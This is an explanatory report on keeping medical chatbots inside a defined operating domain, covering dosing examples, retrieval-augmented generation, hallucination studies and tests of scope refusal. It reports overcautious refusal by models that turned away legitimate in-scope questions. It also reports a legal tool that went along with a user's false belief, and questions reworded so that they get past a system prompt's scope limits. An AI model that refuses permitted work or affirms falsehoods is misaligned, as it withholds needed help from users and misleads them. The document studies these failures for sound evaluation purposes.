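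| Element | Operating domain |
|---|---|
| Users | Pharmacists on the hospital's staff, logged in under their own names |
| Patients covered | Inpatients aged 18 or over who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a body mass index below 30 and stable kidney function |
| Patients excluded | Anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding, in intensive care or on dialysis, or who has severe liver disease, severe burns or cystic fibrosis |
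| Permitted questions | Dose, interval and route for one of 40 listed antibiotics, after the prescriber has chosen the drug |
| Excluded questions | Which antibiotic to use, allergies, interactions, and adjusting doses to measured drug levels |
| Sources | The hospital's antibiotic guideline of 1 September 2026, then the manufacturers' product information as of 1 November 2026; both expire on 1 March 2027 unless a specialist renews them |
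| Language | English |
| Required inputs | Drug, infection, age, sex, height, weight, the two latest creatinine results with their dates, and a yes or no for each excluded condition |
| Form of output | Dose, interval, route, estimated kidney function and the source passage with its date, plus a fixed warning that the chatbot has not checked allergies or interactions |
| At the boundary | Ask for any missing input; otherwise decline, give the reason and pass the question to the on-call antibiotics pharmacist |

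Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Pharmacists often use it to estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × k / creatinine

Clearance is in millilitres per minute, weight in kilograms and creatinine in micromoles per litre. The constant k is 1.23 for men and 1.04 for women. The formula is less reliable for people with obesity and for those whose kidney function is changing, so the domain excludes both groups.

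Five questions show how the domain works. Assume that none of the excluded conditions applies unless the question mentions it.

| Question | In or out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often should a man of 64 with pneumonia receive 1 g of meropenem? He is 178 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, and his creatinine was 90 yesterday and today. | In | The inputs are complete and within the limits |
| What dose of cefuroxime should a woman of 29 receive for a kidney infection? She is 22 weeks pregnant. | Out | The domain excludes pregnancy |
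| How often should a woman of 70 with pneumonia receive 1 g of meropenem? She is 168 cm tall, and her creatinine is steady at 110. | Out until the pharmacist supplies her weight | A required input is missing |
| How often should a man of 58 with pneumonia receive 1 g of meropenem? He is 180 cm tall and weighs 82 kg, and his creatinine was 95 yesterday and 210 today. | Out | His kidney function is not stable |
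| The man of 64 takes valproate for epilepsy. Does that change his meropenem dose? | Out | The answer depends on an interaction |

For the first man, the formula gives a clearance of 76 × 80 × 1.23 / 90, or about 83. Under the manufacturer's standard instructions, patients with a clearance above 50 receive meropenem every eight hours. If the hospital's guideline agrees, the chatbot can give that answer and show the passage.

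Pregnancy changes how quickly the body clears many antibiotics, and some of these drugs can harm the fetus. A good model may well give the right dose of cefuroxime, but this product has no maternity guideline to answer from. If the pharmacist had not mentioned the pregnancy, the question would have looked like an ordinary one about a 29-year-old woman. The chatbot has to ask about pregnancy because it can't assume that a patient isn't pregnant when the user doesn't mention it.

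The missing weight could change the dose. If the woman of 70 weighs 50 kg, her estimated clearance is 33 and the standard interval is 12 hours, which gives 2 g a day. If she weighs 80 kg, her estimated clearance is 53 and the interval is eight hours, which gives 3 g a day. A chatbot that assumed an average weight without saying so would give a precise but unfounded answer. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that products output "unknown", "additional information needed" or "outside scope" when the evidence is weak or the conditions for an answer are not met. "Additional information needed" fits this case, and "outside scope" fits the pregnant patient.

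The question about the 58-year-old man includes every input the formula needs, and either of his creatinine results alone could come from a patient the domain covers. Only the two results together show that his kidneys may be failing. If they are, the formula would overestimate his kidney function, because creatinine takes time to build up in the blood.

The valproate question is the most dangerous of the five because it is worded like a permitted question. The literal answer, that the dose of meropenem stays the same, is true. But meropenem can sharply lower blood levels of valproate, which can lead to seizures, so doctors generally avoid combining the two. The chatbot has to recognise that the question is about a drug interaction, even though it is worded as a question about a dose.

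The same danger exists in the first question if the man takes valproate and nobody mentions it. The chatbot's answer would be correct and inside the domain, but it would omit the most important fact. The fixed warning may help, though a pharmacist who sees it 20 times a day will probably stop reading it. It might be safer to exclude meropenem questions about patients who take valproate, and to require the user to answer yes or no to whether the patient takes it. A narrow domain alone does not prevent omissions, and it can cause them if the designers include only part of a clinical decision.

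Exclusions have another drawback. Age and pregnancy are on Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics, and this domain excludes children and pregnant women. That protects them from untested answers but denies them any benefit from the product. Under Khlaaf's category, the hospital would at least have to record that choice and consider whether a separate maternity or children's version was worth building.

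### Where the driving analogy strains

A chatbot that receives only text depends on the user for the facts that determine whether a question is in scope, whereas a car can detect rain with its own sensors. The user may leave out one of these facts, and requiring certain inputs partly solves this problem. Connecting the chatbot to the patient's electronic record would solve more of it by supplying the weight and blood results automatically, although these may be out of date, such as a weight recorded at an admission three years ago.

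Driving systems also have to interpret what they detect, so their difference from medical chatbots is easy to exaggerate. A camera can pick up cones and police cars, but the system has to work out that the cones close a lane or that the police want nobody to pass. Waymo's freeway failures in November were failures of interpretation. Cars still have a clear advantage because sensors can measure conditions such as rain, speed and location, while a medical chatbot has comparatively few conditions that sensors can measure.

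A patient can also fall outside a medical chatbot's domain abruptly. Rain often gets heavier over several minutes, which gives a car time to slow down, but a chatbot may have already recommended a dose when the user adds, "she's pregnant, by the way." If the domain excludes pregnant patients, the chatbot then has to withdraw its earlier answer as well as decline the next question.

Unlike the weather a car drives in, a chatbot's users can also learn to get around the limits. A pharmacist in a hurry who doesn't know the patient's weight may type "70 kg" because the chatbot won't answer without a number. Every required input creates some temptation to make up a value. Requiring fewer inputs would reduce the temptation, but the chatbot would then answer questions about more patients outside its domain.

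Stopping is a less complete fallback for a chatbot than for a car. Parking a car usually removes most of the danger, but a patient with a serious infection still needs an antibiotic after the chatbot declines to answer, and delay can be harmful. The closest equivalent of a minimal risk condition is to pass the question, with the details already collected, to someone who can answer it. The system has not reached a safe state if the on-call pharmacist doesn't pick up the phone.

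Engineers can let a system keep working with restrictions instead of stopping it. Thorn and colleagues describe reduced modes, such as driving more slowly after a sensor fails. Bensalem and colleagues apply operating domains to LLM agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They treat whether an agent may act separately from how much freedom it has. In their example, a care robot visiting several rooms may not enter one where a clinical procedure is under way, but it may use a poorly lit corridor if it stays below a speed limit. Similarly, when a patient is close to one of the limits, a dosing chatbot could show the relevant guideline passage without calculating a dose.

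The robot example also shows why a single check at the start is not enough. The robot's instructions can show whether a plan breaks the rules, but detecting that a room is in use requires sensors. Similarly, the pharmacists' chatbot may be able to exclude a child based on a question's wording, but it can detect the doubled creatinine only when the results arrive.

### Deriving a domain from data

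Specialists usually write operating domains by hand, which is difficult when many conditions interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) propose deriving the domain from records of past operation instead.

Their method treats each recorded situation as a point described by numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. Around each point it places a bell-shaped function, αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new situation x and N recorded points, the combined score is

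α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby recorded points give the new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-back records, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar situations. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the method narrows the bell curves near those examples until the examples score low.

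They tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real domain they already knew. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of situations like those in the records, over 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the situations inside the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover large areas of the domain. For a safety limit, wrongly rejecting situations is better than wrongly accepting them, though it could make a product much less useful.

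A more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds conditions where data is dense, which are not necessarily conditions where operation is safe. If the records contain dangerous situations that nobody has labelled as outside the domain, the method includes them in it. The researchers intend the method to support domains written by experts, not to replace them.

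The method could technically run on language. Software can convert a question into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that similar texts are usually close together, and the method could then measure distances between questions. But closeness in an embedding mostly reflects similar wording and subject matter. "She is pregnant" and "she is not pregnant" may be close together, although one puts the patient outside the domain. The embedding also can't reflect facts the user left out. Another obstacle is that embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the synthetic tests used between two and twelve. With sparse data in five dimensions, the region already depended heavily on one scaling setting.

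A log of past questions would show what people ask, which is a poor guide to what the chatbot should answer. If pharmacists often asked about children, a domain derived from the log would include children, whether or not the chatbot should answer those questions.

The method seems more promising for the numbers that accompany a question. A hospital could apply it to the age, weight and kidney function of patients for whom a pharmacist had confirmed the chatbot's answer. If almost none of them weighed more than 90 kg, the hospital would know it had little evidence for the top of its 50 to 100 kg range.

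## Narrowing the sources and narrowing the training

The pharmacists' chatbot is allowed to use only two sources, a hospital guideline and the manufacturers' product information, but the LLM that writes its answers has learned from an enormous amount of other text. To deal with this, a developer can either keep a general model and have it answer only from chosen documents, or train a model on medical text so that its knowledge is closer to the questions it will receive. Companies sell both as medical AI, but the evidence for them is very different.

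### How retrieval works and where it fails

The usual way to hold a model to chosen documents is RAG. The table follows a question through the pharmacists' chatbot.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hospital chooses the documents | A document is missing, wrong or out of date |
| Indexing | Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding | A cut separates a dose table from the footnote that excludes dialysis patients |
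| Retrieval | Software turns the question into an embedding and fetches the closest passages | The passages cover the right drug but the wrong patients |
| Answer | The model receives the question and the passages and writes a reply | The model misreads a passage or relies on its memory |
| Citation | The system links each statement to a passage | The passage is real but does not support the statement |
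| Refusal | The system declines if no passage answers the question | It answers anyway, or declines although the answer is there |

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare RAG to an open-book exam. A model that relies on memory may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure court case. A model with retrieval can read the year in the case record, though it can still retrieve the wrong record.

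Most retrieval software looks for text that is similar to the question, which may not be the text that is relevant. A question about meropenem for an adult with failing kidneys may closely resemble a passage about meropenem for children, while the passage needed to determine the dose is a general one about kidney function. Magesh and colleagues also warn about special rules that conflict with more common ones. The common rule usually appears far more often in the model's training data, and the model may follow it even when the special rule is in the prompt. This matters for any hospital whose guideline departs from the usual dose, and such departures are a large part of the reason to give a chatbot the hospital's own guideline.

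### The SmartGuideline test

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions from a small, authoritative collection: the guidelines of NICE, the body that sets treatment standards for the health service in England, and some entries from the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British drug reference. It cites its sources and gives no answer when it finds nothing relevant. AutoMedica tested it in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out AI medical devices, and compared it with GPT-4o working without the collection.

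The MHRA first published results from an early version. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) added a larger round with an improved version. Reviewers checked every answer by hand.

| | SmartGuideline, early version | GPT-4o | SmartGuideline, later version | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 333 | 80 | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

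The early figures count only major hallucinations. The pilot report lists 413 early SmartGuideline tests, which is probably an error, since 413 is 333 plus 80. The omissions here are all withheld answers.

Zero hallucinations in 333 tests does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of 333 clean tests in a row is (1 − r)³³³. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/333) ≈ 0.009

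The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.9%. A system that answered 1,000 questions a day could produce nearly nine major hallucinations daily and still pass. Excluding the 35 omissions, since a withheld answer can't contain a hallucination, leaves 298 questions and raises the limit to about 1.0%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, AutoMedica would need about 3,000 test questions with no hallucinations, and a single hallucination would raise that number to about 4,700. It chose the size of the later study to detect a difference between hallucination rates of zero and about 5%, for which 203 answers from each system are enough.

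The GPT-4o figure is much less precise because it comes from only 80 questions. Six errors in 80 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 16%. Chance would still be very unlikely to produce a gap as large as 0 in 333 versus 6 in 80, so the comparison shows that SmartGuideline did better. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the result can't show how much the same collection would improve a current model.

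The later comparison is also less one-sided when only factual errors are counted. Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, 12 included information that was correct but did not match the source material, eight cited the wrong guideline, and only seven included a factual error. (Some answers had more than one fault.) A system with access to NICE's guidelines will match them better than one without it. Counting every mismatch is fair for a product meant to report what NICE recommends. For measuring how often each system gives false medical information, the relevant comparison is 0 with 7, a smaller but still real difference.

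In the early round, SmartGuideline avoided 7.5 major hallucinations per 100 questions but withheld 10.5 answers that it should have given. Its strict safety rules made it handle slightly different wording poorly, and it could search only NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about drugs. Adding BNF entries improved the results considerably. But even the later version, which could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, gave no answer when someone asked for the "referral criteria".

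The MHRA report gives omissions the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a doctor who receives no information can't act on it. That is reasonable if the doctor then opens the guideline, but less so if the doctor takes "insufficient information" to mean that NICE has no recommendation.

AutoMedica also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each and found that the answers varied mostly in phrasing, with an average score of 97% for similarity of meaning. Consistency is useful to a regulator because it makes test results a better guide to what users will see. But scores like this are poor at detecting small, dangerous differences. Two long answers about methotrexate could be scored as almost identical even if one said "weekly" and the other "daily".

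A more important gap is that the test provides little evidence of whether SmartGuideline would decline a question from outside its collection, such as one about a treatment that NICE has never assessed. The test questions came from NICE guidance and the BNF, so the test measured how well the tool answers questions that its collection covers.

### Retrieval from larger collections

Retrieval has done worse with broader collections. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to three legal research tools, Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters. At the time, LexisNexis was promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal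 database. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. One of the Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Some of the errors would have remained even if every citation had been accurate. Lexis+ AI explained the constitutional test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real and relevant case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A medical chatbot would make a similar error if it quoted a withdrawn guideline as current advice. Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who wrongly believed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and it added further false information about the case. These are old products and their successors may be much better, but the lesson about marketing remains relevant because a link can lead to a real document that does not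 support the sentence beside it.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, examined the steps separately. Eighteen medical experts assessed how GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, with and without retrieval from a collection of mixed medical sources. For each question, the experts worked from a list of facts that a good answer had to include.

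Retrieval was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the 16 highest-ranked passages for each question contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the software retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. The models also made poor use of the retrieved passages. Fewer than half of those they cited were relevant, and GPT-4o left about half of the relevant ones uncited. One of its answers gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

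The experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's responses factual without retrieval and 62% with it. When retrieval did not find the evidence for a required fact, the models were less likely to mention that fact than they were without retrieval. Irrelevant passages seem to have made them leave out facts they would otherwise have included.

The team then made two improvements. The model first reasoned about the case and used that reasoning to write a better search, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. The table shows how each version changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions come from five standard tests, and the hard cases come from the medical journal *JAMA*.

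| Model | Exam questions, ordinary RAG | Exam questions, improved RAG | Hard cases, ordinary RAG | Hard cases, improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Retrieval helped weak models but made no difference to GPT-5.4, the strongest of these and the only one from 2026. Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what standard medical collections contain, so retrieved passages add little but can still lead to wrong answers. Better searching also depends on the model's first guess. In one child's case, that guess was parvovirus, so the model searched for that and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease.

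These results may not contradict SmartGuideline's, because the two systems had very different tasks. SmartGuideline searched a small set of official documents for answers to questions that people had written from those documents, and it could withhold an answer. The mixed collection often lacked the required facts, or the search missed them, and the models usually answered anyway. Exam questions also test established knowledge, where retrieval helps a strong model least. Kim, Sohn and colleagues still expect retrieval to be valuable for new guidelines, hospital protocols and patients' records, which no model could have learned in training.

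They recommend testing any RAG system against the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search software or the collection changes. Measuring the share of statements that a source supports is not enough, because the model might have written the same statements from memory. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey propose measuring the fraction of a model's hallucinations that supplying the sources removes. If a model hallucinates in 20% of its statements without the sources and 5% with them, the fraction is 0.75. For a model that hallucinates in 5% of its statements either way, the fraction is 0. That model might be just as accurate on the test, but its answers can't be expected to change when a guideline does.

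### Clinical search tools against general chatbots

Two recent comparisons of commercial products reached opposite conclusions. The first, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested three general-purpose models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinicians' questions. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version in 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% of medical licensing questions right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general-purpose models also did better on real queries from physicians.

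The review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026) includes comments from a peer reviewer of the first version, who accepted that the basic observation might be right but thought that flaws in the study's design undermined its conclusions.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Doctors had asked OpenEvidence the 620 main questions in June 2026, and each physician received questions from their own specialty. The general-purpose models could search the web. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus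 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by smaller margins.

OpenEvidence had some advantages in this test. The questions came from its own users, and the company ran the survey, although the researchers were independent and agreed on the plan in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system got higher accuracy ratings when its answer was the longer one. But OpenEvidence also came first among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, and on questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created.

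Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies graded answers. Feng and colleagues point out that the rival study's real queries came from an institution's own ChatGPT service, and that 12 physicians scored each answer separately against fixed criteria. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians chose between two answers, which shows which one a specialist prefers but not how often either is dangerous. NOHARM counted dangerous errors, and the search tools built for clinicians had the lowest rates. On balance, the evidence suggests that a good clinical tool can answer clinicians' questions better than a general chatbot, though not reliably. None of these studies can show how much of the difference comes from the sources, since the products also differ in their models, instructions and presentation.

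### Training a model on medical text

Medical training has had disappointing results, even though a model that has read more medicine should know more of it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, which defines hallucination widely enough to include bad reasoning, compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The researchers' test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings. Google's medical model MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while its general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and over 97% when asked to reason step by step.

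The researchers conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge rather than from narrow training. Their audit supports part of this. Physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning, which training on more medical text would probably not fix. But these errors were left after the team had tried to reduce hallucinations, and gaps in knowledge could still cause a larger share of a small medical model's mistakes.

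The models' size and age could also explain the gap. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) dates both to April 2023 and lists them at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about two years later and is almost certainly far larger, though Google does not publish its size. MedGemma is also from 2025, so age can't explain its scores, but even its 27-billion-parameter version is small compared with the leading general models.

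Medical training looks much better when models of the same size are compared. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same sizes on every test of clinical reasoning. GPT-4, a general model, beat them all. Medical training can therefore improve a model, but using a stronger model helped more. The 25-point gap mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak models, and it is not evidence that training on medical text makes a model hallucinate.

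The confounded comparison may still be the relevant one for someone choosing a product. The companies with the strongest general models mostly don't release them for others to retrain, so a hospital or start-up that wants its own medical model usually has to start with a weaker one. The medical training then has to improve that model enough to make up the difference. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in everyday practice.

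Narrow training has a stronger record on narrow tasks. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes and then on a specific task, substantially outperformed much larger general models that received only instructions and a few examples. The tasks involved reading clinical notes, for instance to answer a question about a patient's history. General models have improved a lot since 2023, so the ranking may have changed. But a small model that extracts one kind of fact from a hospital's notes never receives a stranger's question about chest pain, and its errors are easy to count.

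### Custom medical GPTs

A chatbot can also be medical in little more than name. OpenAI's GPT Store lets anyone publish a custom version of ChatGPT with its own title, description and instructions. In January 2026 Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 medical versions in the store. One account had published 690 of them, and about 91% had no user ratings.

The researchers tested 1,500 chatbots: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the usage range and 250 from the bottom. They gave each one a clinical scenario from a medical exam benchmark five times and scored the answers automatically. Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03), so a patient can't judge a chatbot's reliability by its popularity.

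One scenario is far too little to establish an error rate, so this result does not mean that custom medical GPTs give wrong answers 25 to 30% of the time. The method may also have penalised chatbots for correctly declining questions outside their domain. A skin-care chatbot that declined a question about heart disease, for example, would probably score low in an automated comparison with the correct answer. A fair test would ask each chatbot questions within its stated subject and separately score its refusals on questions outside it.

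Ogundoyin and colleagues also gave the scenario to ten open models, nearly all of them trained specifically for medicine. The custom GPTs averaged 0.92 for factual accuracy, while the best open model, Galactica, scored 0.65. Galactica, released in November 2022, was the oldest of the ten and by far the largest. The comparison again favours strong general models over weaker specialised ones. It doesn't show that the customisation helped, because it didn't include plain ChatGPT.

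The variation among the custom GPTs suggests that written instructions alone may not create an operating domain. A title such as "cardiology assistant" sets patients' expectations, but it does not give the model a collection of cardiology guidelines or a reliable way to decline other questions. More than 70% of the 6,233 GPTs had web search switched on, so they could draw on almost any source.

### Why narrow sources are the better bet

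The evidence favours giving a strong general model a narrow task and a small, authoritative collection of documents, over using a model with narrow knowledge. The main reason is that medical questions need a good deal of reasoning and general knowledge even when the task is narrow, and restricting the documents leaves both intact. The pharmacists' chatbot, for example, has to recognise that two creatinine results a day apart may mean failing kidneys, and that a question phrased as being about dose is really about an interaction.

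Leaving children's doses out of the training data is also an unreliable way to stop a chatbot for adults from answering questions about them. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a base model will often guess when it lacks a fact, and the tests that developers use afterwards mostly reward guessing. A model that had never seen a child's dose might calculate one from the adult dose and state it confidently. The developer has to build and test a separate ability to decline such questions.

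Documents are also easier to maintain than what a model learned in training. When a hospital changes its antibiotic guideline, someone can replace the file the same day and check which passages the chatbot now cites. Changing what the model learned takes longer, and it is hard to confirm that the old recommendation is gone from the model.

The evidence for this preference is indirect, since most comparisons of medical and general models involve models that differ in size as well as training, and the products compared differ in more than their sources. A direct test would start with one strong model and make two versions, one with further medical training and one with access to a collection of current guidelines. Both versions, and the original model as a control, would answer the same questions, some inside the operating domain and some outside it. The questions from outside would be the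 most informative, because a general model with a narrow collection still contains information about children, cats and abandoned treatments, and SmartGuideline's clean record does not show that such a model would leave that information out of its answers.

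## Keeping a deployed chatbot inside its domain

Even with a stated domain and a narrow collection, the LLM in the pharmacists' chatbot could write out a child's dose. The product therefore needs controls that work during use. It can refuse a question as out of scope, abstain when it is unsure, or check a draft answer against its sources. A person can then review the answer, and the maker can watch for problems that develop over months of use.

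### Refusing out-of-scope questions

The simplest way to keep a chatbot inside its domain is to state the limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, and a standard reply to questions it should not answer.

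In each of three languages, every assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 outside it. The out-of-scope questions came from a general exam benchmark, so they had nothing to do with the assistant's job. The researchers also asked versions of them that they had reworded to look in scope. Their score combines two percentages in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of in-scope questions the assistant accepts. R is the share of out-of-scope questions it refuses, averaged over the plain and reworded versions. An assistant that answers everything has an A of 100% and an R of 0%, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

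The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most did badly. On average, three of the larger ones, Llama-3.3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3 235B, failed to refuse 12% of the plain out-of-scope questions in English and 83% of the reworded ones. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the reworded questions, but its detailed results show that the two rates differ by 71 percentage points.) Across 12 models from six developers, the averages were about 30% for the plain questions and 74% for the reworded ones.

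The best closed models, which only their makers can run or license, did much better. The table shows their English results alongside those of two open-weight models.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
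| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions a day and 50 of them are plainly out of scope. At these rates, Claude Opus 4.1 would answer two or three of the 50 and wrongly refuse about two of the other 950. GPT-4o mini would answer only one of the 50 but wrongly refuse about 335 legitimate questions, and its users would probably go back to a general-purpose chatbot.

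Reminding the model of its task can help a great deal. Lei and colleagues added a short instruction after the user's question that told the model to return to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54% to 95% and GPT-5's from 89% to 92%. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite too cautious, reducing its acceptance of in-scope questions from 97% to 57% and its score from 80% to 71%. Asking the model to restate the question in its simplest form before responding worked better for Flash-Lite (84%) but less well for Llama (77%). A reminder is easy to add, so it is worth trying, but a developer has to test it on the model used in the product.

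One failure can also lead to others. After a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 70B answered a single reworded question, it refused only 53% of plain out-of-scope questions, down from nearly 100%. A separate check on each message might prevent this. In medicine, though, the check would need facts from earlier in the conversation, because a question like "and how often?" may be out of scope only if the patient is a child.

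All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published retest with models from 2026, which may do considerably better. But out-of-scope questions are also easier to recognize in this test than in a medical product. An exam question about physics is easy to tell apart from a request for an appointment, while a question about cefuroxime for a pregnant woman differs by only one fact from a question the pharmacists' chatbot should answer. A hospital would learn more by testing with pairs of questions that are identical except for a fact that puts one of them out of scope.

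Ordinary code can enforce some limits without a language model's judgment. If the pharmacist enters the patient's age and weight in a form, the code can reject every question about a 12-year-old, however it is worded. The model then has to judge only the limits that depend on language, such as whether a question about a dose is really about a drug interaction.

### Abstaining when unsure

Even when a question is in scope, the system may be likely to get it wrong. Ideally, it would abstain whenever its chance of being right fell below the confidence threshold, but it first has to estimate that chance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning.

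They used ten answers per question. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer in spite of the different wording. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If all ten answers were G12C, the entropy would be 0. If seven were G12C and three were G12D, it would be

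−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Five different answers, each given twice, would raise the entropy to 1.61. If a developer set the limit at 0.5, the system would abstain in the last two cases. The method works without anyone knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive for unfamiliar questions. It requires the model to generate about ten times as much text, and the answers must then be compared.

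A common measure of such methods is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a simpler entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now very old.

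The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers say to take methotrexate daily, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten correctly said weekly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect arbitrary errors, meaning those where another attempt might give a different answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) warns that LLMs readily repeat the same wrong answer. In a pilot study with a small Llama 3 model, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of hallucinations.

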